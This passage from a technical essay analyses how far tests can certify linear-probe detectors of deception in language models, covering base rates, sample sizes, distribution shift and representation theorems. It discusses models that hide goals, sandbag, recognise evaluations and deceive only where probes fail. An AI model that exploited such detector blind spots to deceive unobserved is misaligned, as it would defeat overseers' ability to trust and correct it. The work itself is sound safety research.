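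*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect on a related task, detecting agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alarms were correct when 2% of runs contained an attack, and 0.4% when 0.1% did. At the 2% attack rate, the share of correct alarms was 11.7% if the harmless runs were all ordinary, but 3.9% if they were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A false-alarm rate measured on routine conversations may therefore understate the rate for honest responses about topics such as fraud or fiction.

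Benchmarks often use a higher rate of misbehaviour than a detector will encounter in deployment. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and, when 8% of cases are bad, at least 70% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that only just meets both conditions has a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. If 1 case in 10,000 were bad, about 1 in 370 of its alarms would be correct.

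### How many tests a limit needs

So far, η₁ and the miss rate have been exact properties of a distribution, but an auditor has only a sample. Suppose the detector catches all n deceptive responses in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the responses are independent, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives a 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

> m ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

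A higher miss rate would have produced at least one miss in more than 95% of such tests. The 3 in the approximation is the natural logarithm of 20. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to certify trained control policies.

The limit on the miss rate is 7.8% for the 37 runs with false claims that Zhang and colleagues' probe caught at its loosest threshold. The auditor who needs a miss rate below 5.2% would need 57 deceptive responses without a miss. A limit of 1% takes 299, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same number for harmful outputs. Very low limits require far more samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) says that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling takes about three billion runs. Confirming the figure of 4 in a million from the Gaussian-type tail would take about 800,000 independent deceptive responses.

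If the test includes misses, the limit rises. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates exact limits at 90% confidence, which we can read as limits on a miss rate:

| Misses in the test | Limit from 100 cases | Limit from 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 5.1% |

A test without failures also does little to distinguish one low failure rate from another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that doubling the odds that a failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% takes 138 trials without a failure, and multiplying those odds by ten takes 458.

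Label errors limit how low a miss rate a test can show. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. If the same share of the responses labeled "deceptive" in a test were really honest, a perfect detector would classify them as honest, and each would count as a miss. With 300 responses labeled deceptive, the detector would have only about an 11% chance of finishing the test with no recorded misses.

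The number n must count independent cases. If an auditor writes ten scenarios and samples 300 deceptive responses from each, n appears to be 3,000, and 3/n would give a limit of 0.1%. But if the detector either catches or misses all the responses from a given scenario, the test has only ten independent results, and the limit is 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One of OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, while one of Anthropic's counted tasks on which a model had up to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly as n, because the formula assumes independent trials. No limit can be calculated from a reported rate of 0% without the number of cases.

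### Many deceptive acts

A limit on the miss rate applies to one response at a time, but a deployed model produces millions. If a model deceives 1,000 times and the detector misses 1% of its deceptions, we should expect ten misses. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. A 1% miss rate is therefore far too high when a single undetected deception, such as a false report that a security check succeeded, could cause serious harm. To keep the chance of any miss in those 1,000 deceptions to at most 5%, without assuming how misses cluster, the miss rate must be at most 0.005%. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 60,000 independent deceptive responses without a miss.

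Repetition can also help the auditor. If catching one lie exposes a model, even a weak detector may be enough. A detector that misses half of all lies, with independent misses, has about a 0.1% chance of missing all of ten lies. But this reasoning fails if the misses all have the same cause.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional company when the system prompt marked them as enterprise users, and to deny having this goal. Their detector caught 94% of the denials to enterprise users at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt marked the user as being on the free tier, where the model behaved normally, the detector flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denials would not be lies, but an auditor looking for the goal would still learn nothing from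 the flags on the free tier.

Suppose an auditor picks one of the two tiers at random and asks ten times. The chance that none of the ten denials raises an alarm is about 41%, because an auditor who picks the free tier will probably see no alarm however the questions are worded. If misses were independent, the average detection rate of 48% over the two tiers would make that chance 0.52¹⁰, or 0.14%.

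Misses can also cluster by subject. Cooney and colleagues tested their true-and-false-facts probe on Qwen 3.5 27B when prompts instructed the model to lie. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.95 on varied trivia questions but 0.50, which is chance, when the model denied knowing the user's gender, and asking more questions about gender would not have improved detection.

False alarms also accumulate. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag an honest model about ten times in 1,000 answers, so an auditor cannot treat a single alarm as proof that the model lied. Counting alarms helps if the model lies often. If it lies in 100 of the 1,000 answers and the detector catches 99% of those lies, the expected number of alarms rises from 10 to 108. A single lie raises it only to about 11, which is well within the normal variation for an honest model.

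## The inputs on which the readout must hold

The limits on the miss rate so far assume that deceptive responses in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. In practice they rarely do, and a representation that looks linear on one set of inputs may not look linear on another. Lee and colleagues give the example of GloVe, a set of word embeddings that scored 75% on analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". The same embeddings scored below 30% on a larger benchmark of such analogies.

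A hypothesis about deception therefore needs a *distribution clause*, which states the inputs on which the readout must hold.

### Four clauses

| Clause | The readout must work on | What would support the clause |
|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs | Every text the model can process | A proof about the network itself |
| A described class | Every text that meets stated conditions | A reason why all members of the class are alike, and a check that deployment stays inside it |
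| The deployment distribution | Nearly all deceptive responses that occur in use | A random sample from deployment with reliable labels |
| The test distribution | Nearly all deceptive responses of the kind tested | The test |

Testing can never show that the readout holds on all possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. Support would have to come from the weights, for example from a proof that no text can activate the few concepts whose interference would hide a deception. With random concept vectors in 5,000 dimensions, about eight well-chosen concepts were enough to hide it. The possible inputs also include gibberish, for which "deceptive" has no clear meaning.

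A described class can exclude the gibberish. Garg and colleagues use such a class in their theorems: all inputs with at most k active concepts. But an auditor can't tell from a text whether it belongs to that class, because nobody has a list of the model's concepts. The class from the earlier example, yes-or-no answers to one fixed question about the model's goals, is more practical because software can send everything else to a human. Natarajan and colleagues similarly advise organisations to match their probes to the deception they most fear.

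The readout still has to work on every member of the class, including those not tested. To claim that it does, we need some reason to think the members are alike inside the model, such as the shared mechanism that Smith and colleagues consider necessary for a detector to generalise.

A clause about the deployment distribution is less strict, since it allows a few misses if they are rare in use. To check it directly, an auditor would label a random sample of responses from deployment. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the auditor would have to label about 57,000 responses to find the 57 deceptive ones needed for a limit of 5.2%, and labels are least reliable in deployment. The sample also goes out of date as users bring new tasks.

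A benchmark directly supports the clause only for the test distribution. This version of the clause is much easier to establish than the one about deployment, though it isn't logically weaker, since a readout could fail an unusually hard test and still do well in use. To extend the result to deployment, we need a limit on how much the two distributions differ.

### How far a test result carries

Let P be the distribution of deceptive responses in the test and Q their distribution in deployment. Both exclude honest responses, because a detector can only miss deceptive ones. Let M be the set of deceptive responses that the detector passes as honest. The miss rate is then P(M) in the test and Q(M) in deployment.

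The *shift factor* B is the largest value of Q(A)/P(A) over all kinds A of deceptive response. The missed responses M are themselves one such kind, so

> deployment miss rate ≤ B × test miss rate.

We can also measure the difference by subtraction. The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest gap between Q(A) and P(A) over all kinds A. Applying this to M gives

> deployment miss rate ≤ test miss rate + TV.

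If the test miss rate is 0.1% and B is 100, the miss rate in deployment can be at most 10%. A detector reaches this limit if it misses all deception of one type and no other, and that type makes up 0.1% of the deception in the test and 10% in deployment. With the same B, an auditor who needs a deployment miss rate below 5.2% would have to show a test miss rate below 0.052%. That takes about 5,800 deceptive responses without a miss, instead of the 57 needed to show a test miss rate below 5.2%.

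Which limit is more useful depends on how the distribution changes. In each row below, the test miss rate is 0.1%:

| Change from testing to deployment | B | TV | Limit from B | Limit from TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type grows from 0.1% to 10% of all deception | 100 | 0.099 | 10% | 10% |
| Half of the tested deception disappears, and the rest doubles its share | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 50.1% |
| A type absent from the test makes up 2% of deception | Infinite | 0.02 | None | 2.1% |

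In the last row, the new type has a share of zero in the test, so the ratio's denominator is zero and no finite B exists, however rare the new type is. The limit from TV still holds, but only because it counts the whole 2% as missed.

We can combine the two. If a share q of the deception in deployment belongs to kinds absent from the test, and B is the largest ratio for the other kinds, then

> deployment miss rate ≤ q + B × test miss rate.

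*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) contains a more general bound with the same structure. One term reweights the error measured in testing, and another accounts for the worst feasible error in regions where the test distribution is uninformative. The share q corresponds here to the unlisted types in the coverage argument.

B is hard to estimate in practice because nearly every text in deployment is new, so the ratio for individual texts could be extremely large. An auditor would have to group texts into types, compare each type's share in the test with its share in deployment, and assume that the detector's miss rate *within* a type is the same in both. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) discusses a measure of this kind, the *weight ratio*, which compares the two distributions over a chosen collection of subsets and corresponds to 1/B. Broader types usually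 give a smaller B but make the assumption less plausible. For example, "lies about money" may have the same share in both distributions but be in English in the test and in Portuguese in deployment.

### What the theory of domain shift adds

These bounds are simple cases of a theory that machine-learning researchers developed for problems such as training a spam filter on one group's email and using it for someone else. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) first proves a version of the TV bound with an extra term for cases in which the two domains label the same input differently. That term is zero here if x includes everything the model reads, because the same model giving the same response to the same text gets the same label.

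They see two problems with the bound. Samples from arbitrary distributions can't give an accurate estimate of the distance, and the distance includes many differences that have no effect on the classifier. Their second theorem counts only differences that matter to the chosen class of classifiers. For linear detectors, and leaving out sampling error, it says

> deployment error ≤ test error + G + λ.

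Two linear detectors may disagree at different rates in testing and in deployment. G is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of detectors. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and deployment error that any single linear detector can achieve.

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about λ, which is small if one readout tracks deception accurately on both distributions. But the hypothesis does not limit G, so a detector fitted to the test data can fail in deployment even though a good linear detector exists. An auditor also cannot measure λ without labels from deployment, which is why *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the non-estimable term.

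G is easier to estimate in principle, because unlabelled responses are enough. But with 5,000 activations, the theorem's allowance for sampling error falls below 0.01 only after tens of billions of responses from each side. Rare deception causes a worse problem, because the theorem limits errors over all responses, including honest ones. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, replacing every deceptive response with an entirely new type changes the overall distribution by at most 0.1%. G would barely change even if the miss rate rose from 0% to 100%.

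If the shift between the training and test distributions is unlimited, learning theory offers no guarantee for a detector that must always give a verdict. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that much of the literature assumes a bounded ratio between the two distributions, and that learning under arbitrary shift is impossible in the standard setting. One reason, given by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), is that an adversary who finds one error can repeat it until the error rate is as high as they like.

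Their algorithm lets the classifier abstain. It fits a classifier to labelled examples, then takes a batch of unlabelled new ones and searches for alternative classifiers that agree with the first on the old examples but disagree with it on many of the new ones. It abstains on the new examples where they disagree. If some classifier in the class is perfect on both the old and new distributions, the algorithm makes few errors on the new examples, however different they are, and rarely abstains on examples like the old ones.

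For a deception monitor, abstaining would mean sending a response to a human reviewer. Using the hypothesis this way is attractive because it replaces an assumption about B with the assumption that a perfect linear detector exists. But the guaranteed error shrinks only as √(d/n), where n is the number of labelled examples, and it is again an error over all responses, not just the deceptive ones. To limit the miss rate to 1% when one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the guaranteed error would have to be below one in 100,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about 50 trillion labelled responses. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the best classifier is wrong about even one example in a million, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below one in 1,000. Reviewers may also have to read every response if all of them look new in deployment.

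### When the model picks the occasion

A spam filter faces people who adapt to it, but the filter itself doesn't write the spam. With deception, the system under test also helps to determine the distribution. Suppose that occasions of type c make up a share s(c) of deployment, and that the model deceives on a fraction π(c) of them. Then the share of all deceptive responses that come from type c is

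> Q(c) = s(c)π(c) / (sum of s × π over all types).

An auditor can estimate s(c) from usage logs. But π is part of the model's *policy*, the way it responds to each input, and is what the auditor is trying to find out. If π is zero for every type but one, that type accounts for all the deception in deployment, even if it rarely comes up. Suppose that type made up 0.1% of the deception in the test, and the readout misses all deception of that type and no other. Then the test miss rate is 0.1%, B is 1,000, and the deployment miss rate is 100%.

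If we know nothing about π, the only safe limit is therefore the miss rate on the worst type of occasion:

> deployment miss rate ≤ the largest m(c) over all c on which the model might deceive,

where m(c) is the readout's miss rate on type c. An average over types, however carefully an auditor weights it, can't replace this maximum.

This can matter even if the model has no information about the detector, provided that whatever triggers the deception also moves the activations outside the region where the readout was fitted. Smith and colleagues mention a system that pretends to be helpful during testing and acts against its developers once deployed. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the general case, in which a system performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some deployment input, as a particularly concerning way for an advanced system to fail. In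 March 2025, Apollo Research reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. If a model deceives only when it detects no sign of a test, and it recognises every test, the auditor never observes its natural deceptions and has to test the readout on elicited lies. In that case, B may well be infinite.

Vompa's interference bound has the same problem. It covers typical inputs, but it doesn't cover a model that deceives mainly on inputs where interference is high. In the earlier example with a million concepts, covering the worst combination of them raised the sufficient width from about 3,000 dimensions to about 430,000.

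An auditor can prepare for the worst case by testing each type of occasion separately. Suppose there are 20 known types, and the detector catches 57 independent deceptive responses of each type without a miss, or 1,140 in total. If any type had a miss rate of 5.2% or more, the chance of this result would be below 5%. The limit applies to every type at once, however the model distributes its deception among them. It may not hold if the model's behaviour depends on finer distinctions. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained a model that changed its behaviour with the customer's subscription tier. Twenty types of deception, 50 subjects and 40 languages make 40,000 combinations, and testing each in the same way would take about 2.3 million deceptive responses.

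Users mostly decide which occasions arise, and this also limits how often deception can go undetected. If the readout would miss a deception on a share u of all the occasions in deployment, then undetected deceptions make up at most u of all responses, whatever the model's policy. With u = 0.1%, a million responses contain at most 1,000 of them. This bound can be useful when the harm grows with the number of deceptions, but the miss rate could still be 100% if the model deceives only on the occasions where the readout fails. To estimate u, an auditor would have to make the model deceive on a random sample of real prompts and assume that elicited deception produces the same activations as spontaneous deception.

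### What happens on new kinds of deception

Researchers can't sample the inputs on which a future model might deceive, but they can approximate the problem by training a detector on some kinds of deception and testing it on others.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two simple datasets, one built from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other from short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers consider such probes promising for future monitoring,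 but judge their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

The shift bound supports that conclusion. A miss rate of 1% gives no guarantee once B reaches 100, and a miss rate of 5% gives none once B reaches 20. The corrected threshold of Cooney and colleagues lowered the detection rate of their re-implemented probe to 73.2%, and the resulting miss rate of 26.8% gives no guarantee once B exceeds about 3.7.

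It is also unclear what carried over from the simple datasets to the realistic ones. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes just by reading the transcripts, and that some of the probe's false alarms were on honest confessions of earlier deception. Both findings suggest that the tested deceptions were fairly visible in the text, and the researchers wanted to see harder settings where the deception would not be so visible. Smith and colleagues grant that a detector trained on simple deception might generalise, but they object that nobody can yet check this for strategic deception, because there are no examples that researchers can label with enough confidence.

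A probe on a smaller model did worse on some of the same data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the role-playing scenarios. It had an AUROC of 0.606 on *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), whereas a probe trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.869. On reports that concealed insider trading, the role-playing probe had an AUROC of 0.706, and a probe trained on such reports reached 0.936.

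To find out why, they took the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most and used labels from the new dataset to select about 15. A probe restricted to these directions, with weights fitted only to role-playing data, reached 0.832 on sandbagging and 0.929 on the insider-trading reports. The role-playing data could therefore produce a fairly good readout, but only for someone who already knew which directions to ignore. When a language model selected directions from written descriptions, without any data from the new settings, the probe improved to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. In the terms used earlier, the results on these datasets support the existence claim but not the procedure.

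*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on a much wider range of lies. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Detectors that worked in one setting often failed in another, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. One probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge.

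*Beyond Liars' Bench* also makes it possible to separate a missing signal from a badly chosen readout. One of its probes reads Mistral Small's activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The study fitted this probe both to lies from outside the benchmark and to half of each benchmark dataset. At the deeper of two layers, the AUROCs were:

| What the model lies about | Trained on outside lies | Trained on the same dataset |
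|---|---|---|
| Whether it is, for example, a human | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows hazardous information | 0.12 | 0.95 |

A linear readout could separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly in three of the four datasets, but training the probe on other data produced none of these readouts. The right-hand column allows a different readout for each dataset, so it doesn't show that λ is small. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) has better evidence on that point. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truthfulness worked well on only some of the honesty benchmarks, but probes trained on all the datasets together did well on every benchmark, so a shared direction exists at least for those datasets. Similarly, training on more varied styles helped with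 restyled text.

How well a probe transfers seems to depend on what changes between the training and test inputs. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on science and history, with perfect transfer in every case. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template. A change of subject within a fixed format is perhaps the easiest shift for a probe to handle.

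EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, ran five linear probes on a deliberately mixed set of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly below chance on at least one. One of the contest's own baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.950 for a Qwen model on one validation set and 0.617 on the other. EleutherAI thinks the probes pick up real signals whose relation to lying changes with the context. That is worse for a guarantee than a signal that fades, because a detector that performs below chance tends to give deceptive responses lower scores than honest ones.

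More flexible detectors have the same difficulty. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., Anthropic, August 21, 2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. The models lied by contradicting facts they had stated correctly before, denying abilities they had, agreeing with users' mistakes or misdescribing their own reasoning. The paper then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer the question "did you lie?". On those types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it was only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Neither longer training nor a more varied mixture of lies closed the gap. Training helped with other lies when they were superficially similar to the training examples. For example, training on one kind of denied ability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training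 on factual lies did not help with role-play.

These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than linear readouts. Fine-tuning changed the network's computation, and the verdict was the whole model's answer to a question. The result therefore can't refute the claim that some fixed readout of the original activations tracks lying, and Hopkins and colleagues say that methods based on internal representations may do better. The study does undermine the inference from a good test score to good performance on an untested type. Anyone who expects linear readouts to generalize more reliably needs a reason specific to them. The simplicity of a linear function is a weak reason, because with thousands of activations it still has plenty of freedom to fit surface features, and the linear probes above failed in much the same way.

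Some of the gap may also come from the labels. About a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples, so a perfect lie detector might not have scored 1.0. In one setting, a star marked the correct option in the worked examples that the model saw. When the star appeared beside a wrong option, models often chose it and justified the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues counted this as a lie, but they suggest that the process that writes the justification may have no information about why the model chose that answer. In that case the model conceals nothing, and there may be no signal of lying for a readout to detect. Including such responses in the distribution clause could make the hypothesis false even if the readout detected every lie in which the model contradicted its beliefs.

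## The models for which the hypothesis is asserted

The evidence so far concerns particular networks, which developers keep replacing. A guarantee that also applies to later networks needs a *model clause*, which states the networks for which an auditor must be able to find a good readout. The clause has to specify a limited class of networks because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some possible networks have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find.

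The narrowest class is a single network with frozen weights. An auditor can examine that network directly, but the guarantee lapses with the next update. A wider class contains every network that a given training process (an architecture, training data, an objective and a random starting point) can produce. An auditor could sample from this class by running the process repeatedly. If a procedure finds a good readout for all of 20 independently trained networks, the formula for tests without a miss gives 95% confidence that the procedure fails on at most 14% of the networks the process produces. With only one trained network, the limit on the failure rate rises to 95%, which is almost useless. For the largest models, which a developer may be able to train only once, support for the clause must therefore come from an argument that training itself leads to linear accessibility.

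### Equal outputs and the final layer

The closest thing to such an argument is a theorem about models with the same outputs. Most language models have one fixed vector g(y) for each possible next token y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h(x)·g(y)), where h(x) is the vector of final-layer activations for input x.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state the theorem, which several earlier groups had developed. Suppose two models each have d final-layer activations and assign the same probability to every next token after every text. Suppose also that one of them meets a *diversity condition*, meaning that its activations span all d dimensions and so do the differences between its token vectors. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that

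> h(x) = A h′(x) for every text x,

where h and h′ are the final-layer activations of the two models. The condition on token vectors is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

The proof is short. If we compare each token with a fixed reference token y₀, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels:

> log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = h(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

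The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of y against y₀, which is the same for both models. We can choose d tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. The d equations for these tokens give h(x) as a linear function of the log-odds, which are a linear function of h′(x). The map from h′(x) to h(x) is invertible because the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions.

Any readout of the first model then has an exact equivalent in the second. Since w·h(x) + b = w·A h′(x) + b, the weights Aᵀw (where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped) and the same constant b give every response the same score in the second model. For example, if the toy model's activations are related to those of a second model by h₁ = h₁′ + 2h₂′ and h₂ = h₂′, the readout 0.3h₁ + 0.1h₂ − 0.5 becomes 0.3h₁′ + 0.7h₂′ − 0.5. The deceptive response at (4, 2) in the toy model is at (0, 2) in the second model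 and still scores 0.9.

If we attribute beliefs to a system only to predict its behaviour, as Smith and colleagues do, two networks that behave identically on every text hold the same beliefs and lie in the same responses. The target therefore also carries over from one network to the other, so the miss rate is the same.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a version for models that add a constant to each token's score. The two sets of activations can then also differ by a fixed shift, and changing b corrects for this. An auditor can find A without labels by running both models on d texts with linearly independent activations and solving the resulting equations. Given a good readout for one model, the auditor can therefore derive one for any other model with equal outputs.

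The same equations show how little a final-layer readout can add. Because the token differences span the space, we can write any w as a weighted sum of the d chosen differences, with weights c₁, …, c_d. If ℓᵢ(x) is the log-odds of token i, then

> w·h(x) = c₁ℓ₁(x) + c₂ℓ₂(x) + … + c_dℓ_d(x).

Anyone with the model's next-token probabilities can compute this sum without seeing the activations. Under the diversity condition, deception is therefore linearly accessible at the final layer only if one can already detect it from those probabilities.

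*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of activations. The final layer can then contain components that don't affect the next-token probabilities. The linear map relates only the components that do, so one model could store a perfect indicator of deception in the components without an effect, while another model with the same outputs had no such indicator.

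They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties each hold in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them. For example, suppose that each text is followed by a question, such as whether the text is in English. A model has one such property if a linear boundary separates the texts after which its most likely answer is "yes" from those after which it is "no". If the question is "did you lie?", the boundary separates the responses that the model would label as lies from those it would not. If the model always answers "no", even after lying, this boundary doesn't help to find its lies. Even when the theorem covers a property, it is possible that none of the models have it.

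### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same outputs, so the class in the theorem is too small to cover a developer's next model. We need a version of the theorem for models whose outputs are close. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-probability lost by using one model's probabilities to predict tokens that the other generates. Ordinary training minimises the same quantity, with the training data in place of the other model.

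A small KL divergence is not enough. Consider two models with two final-layer activations each and four groups of responses:

| Group | Activations in model A | Activations in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, first group | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Deceptive, second group | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Honest, first group | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Honest, second group | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Suppose each group has its own typical next token, whose vector has length 10 and points in the same direction as the group's activations. Both models give the typical token a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005. The readout h₁ + h₂ separates deceptive from honest responses perfectly in model A, but no linear readout can do so in model B, because the line between the two deceptive groups crosses the line between the two honest ones at (0, 0).

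The models assign similar probabilities to the likely tokens but differ in which of the very unlikely tokens they make least likely. The positions of the groups depend on this difference, but it has almost no effect on the KL divergence, which weights the difference at each token by the token's probability.

Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result with a construction of this kind. For any positive bound on the KL divergence, however small, there are two models that meet the bound but whose final layers are far from any linear relation. In one simulated pair, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the two sets of activations, after the best linear matching, stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible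 training loss and still have dissimilar representations, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that a readout from one model will work on the other.

They also found a milder case in practice. Two image classifiers from separate training runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The correlation between the two classifiers was 0.55. These networks had only two final-layer activations, which leaves few ways to arrange the classes. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their output distributions were not close.

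A stricter measure of closeness does give a bound. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares rescaled log-probabilities, so that disagreements about unlikely tokens count too. If two models are within ε on this distance and meet some technical conditions, the dissimilarity between their final layers is at most

> 2dε.

A dissimilarity of 0 means that the layers match after rotation and rescaling, and values near 1 mean that they are unrelated. With 4,096 activations, the bound guarantees a dissimilarity of at most 0.1 only if ε is at most about 0.000012. The distance between the two image classifiers was about 1.55, which gives a bound of about 6, too large to rule out that their layers are unrelated. The bound is not tight, since measured dissimilarity grew more slowly than 2dε. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations.

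Dissimilarity is an average over directions, so even a value of 0.1 would not protect a deception readout. If the activations are uncorrelated, 409 of the 4,096 directions could fail to match at all while the rest match perfectly, and the direction that matters for deception could be among the 409.

### Closeness on deceptive responses

A follow-up by some of the same researchers uses a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' *logits*, the token scores before conversion to probabilities, and prove that a small average difference implies nearly linearly related final layers. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every token always has at least some minimum probability τ. In that case

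> (logit distance)² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

This matters when developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", a common way to make a cheaper model. In an image experiment, a student trained to minimise the KL divergence between its outputs and the teacher's lost the linear separation between visual attributes, while a student trained to match the teacher's logits kept it. A deception readout that works on a teacher may therefore have no equivalent in a student with almost the same outputs.

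We can work out directly how much error a readout picks up in such a transfer. In the second model, we can use the same weights c₁, …, c_d on that model's own token differences. If the log-odds of token i differ between the models by δᵢ(x), the readout's score changes by c₁δ₁(x) + … + c_dδ_d(x), so

> change in score ≤ (length of c) × (length of δ(x)).

This bound suits a guarantee better than an overall similarity score because it applies to the readout we care about, but it has two weaknesses.

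The length of δ(x) has to be small on deceptive responses, and a small average over all responses doesn't ensure this. Suppose c has length 1, the typical length of δ(x) over all responses is 0.01, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. The typical length on deceptive responses can then be as large as √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.32. The earlier bound for a 1% miss rate allowed a typical error of only 0.05.

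The minimum length of c also grows as the deception signal's effect on the next token shrinks. For the readout to rise by 1 when the signal switches on, the length of c must be at least 1 divided by the length of the resulting change in the chosen tokens' log-odds. If that change has length 0.1, c has length at least 10, and the transfer can multiply differences between the models tenfold. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a hidden belief that barely influences what the model writes next.

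Lee and Kondor prove a robust version of their theorem: if two models' outputs approximately agree, a linear map approximately aligns their final layers. The error similarly depends on how well conditioned the map from activations to token scores is. That map is poorly conditioned if some directions in activation space have little effect on any score. They also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels for Mistral, by aligning only the directions to which at least one monitor responds. Such a transfer is useful, but it requires a working monitor to start from, and the transferred monitor misses what the original misses.

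### What the theorems leave out

All these theorems concern the final layer, whereas deception probes often work better in middle layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. Middle layers are also where a probe could reveal something that the next-token probabilities don't. Extending the analysis to these layers would require a theorem about intermediate representations, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem.

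Equal outputs are not enough for such a theorem. Suppose a middle layer represents two honest responses as (0, 0) and (2, 0) and a deceptive one as (1, 1), so that h₂ detects the deception. An engineer adds one step that replaces h₂ with h₂ + h₁², and a later step that subtracts h₁² again. The network's outputs stay the same for every text. Between the two steps, however, the honest responses are at (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the deceptive response is at their midpoint, (1, 2), so no linear readout can separate it from both.

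Nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce this particular detour. But to rule out detours of this kind, we need an argument about how training shapes the layers.

### When training lines concepts up

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves the training process exactly for a simple case in which the data have two binary concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). For each colour, the difference between the average activations for squares and for circles gives a shape direction. The *alignment* α is the cosine of the angle between the two shape directions, so α = 1 means that shape has the same direction for both colours.

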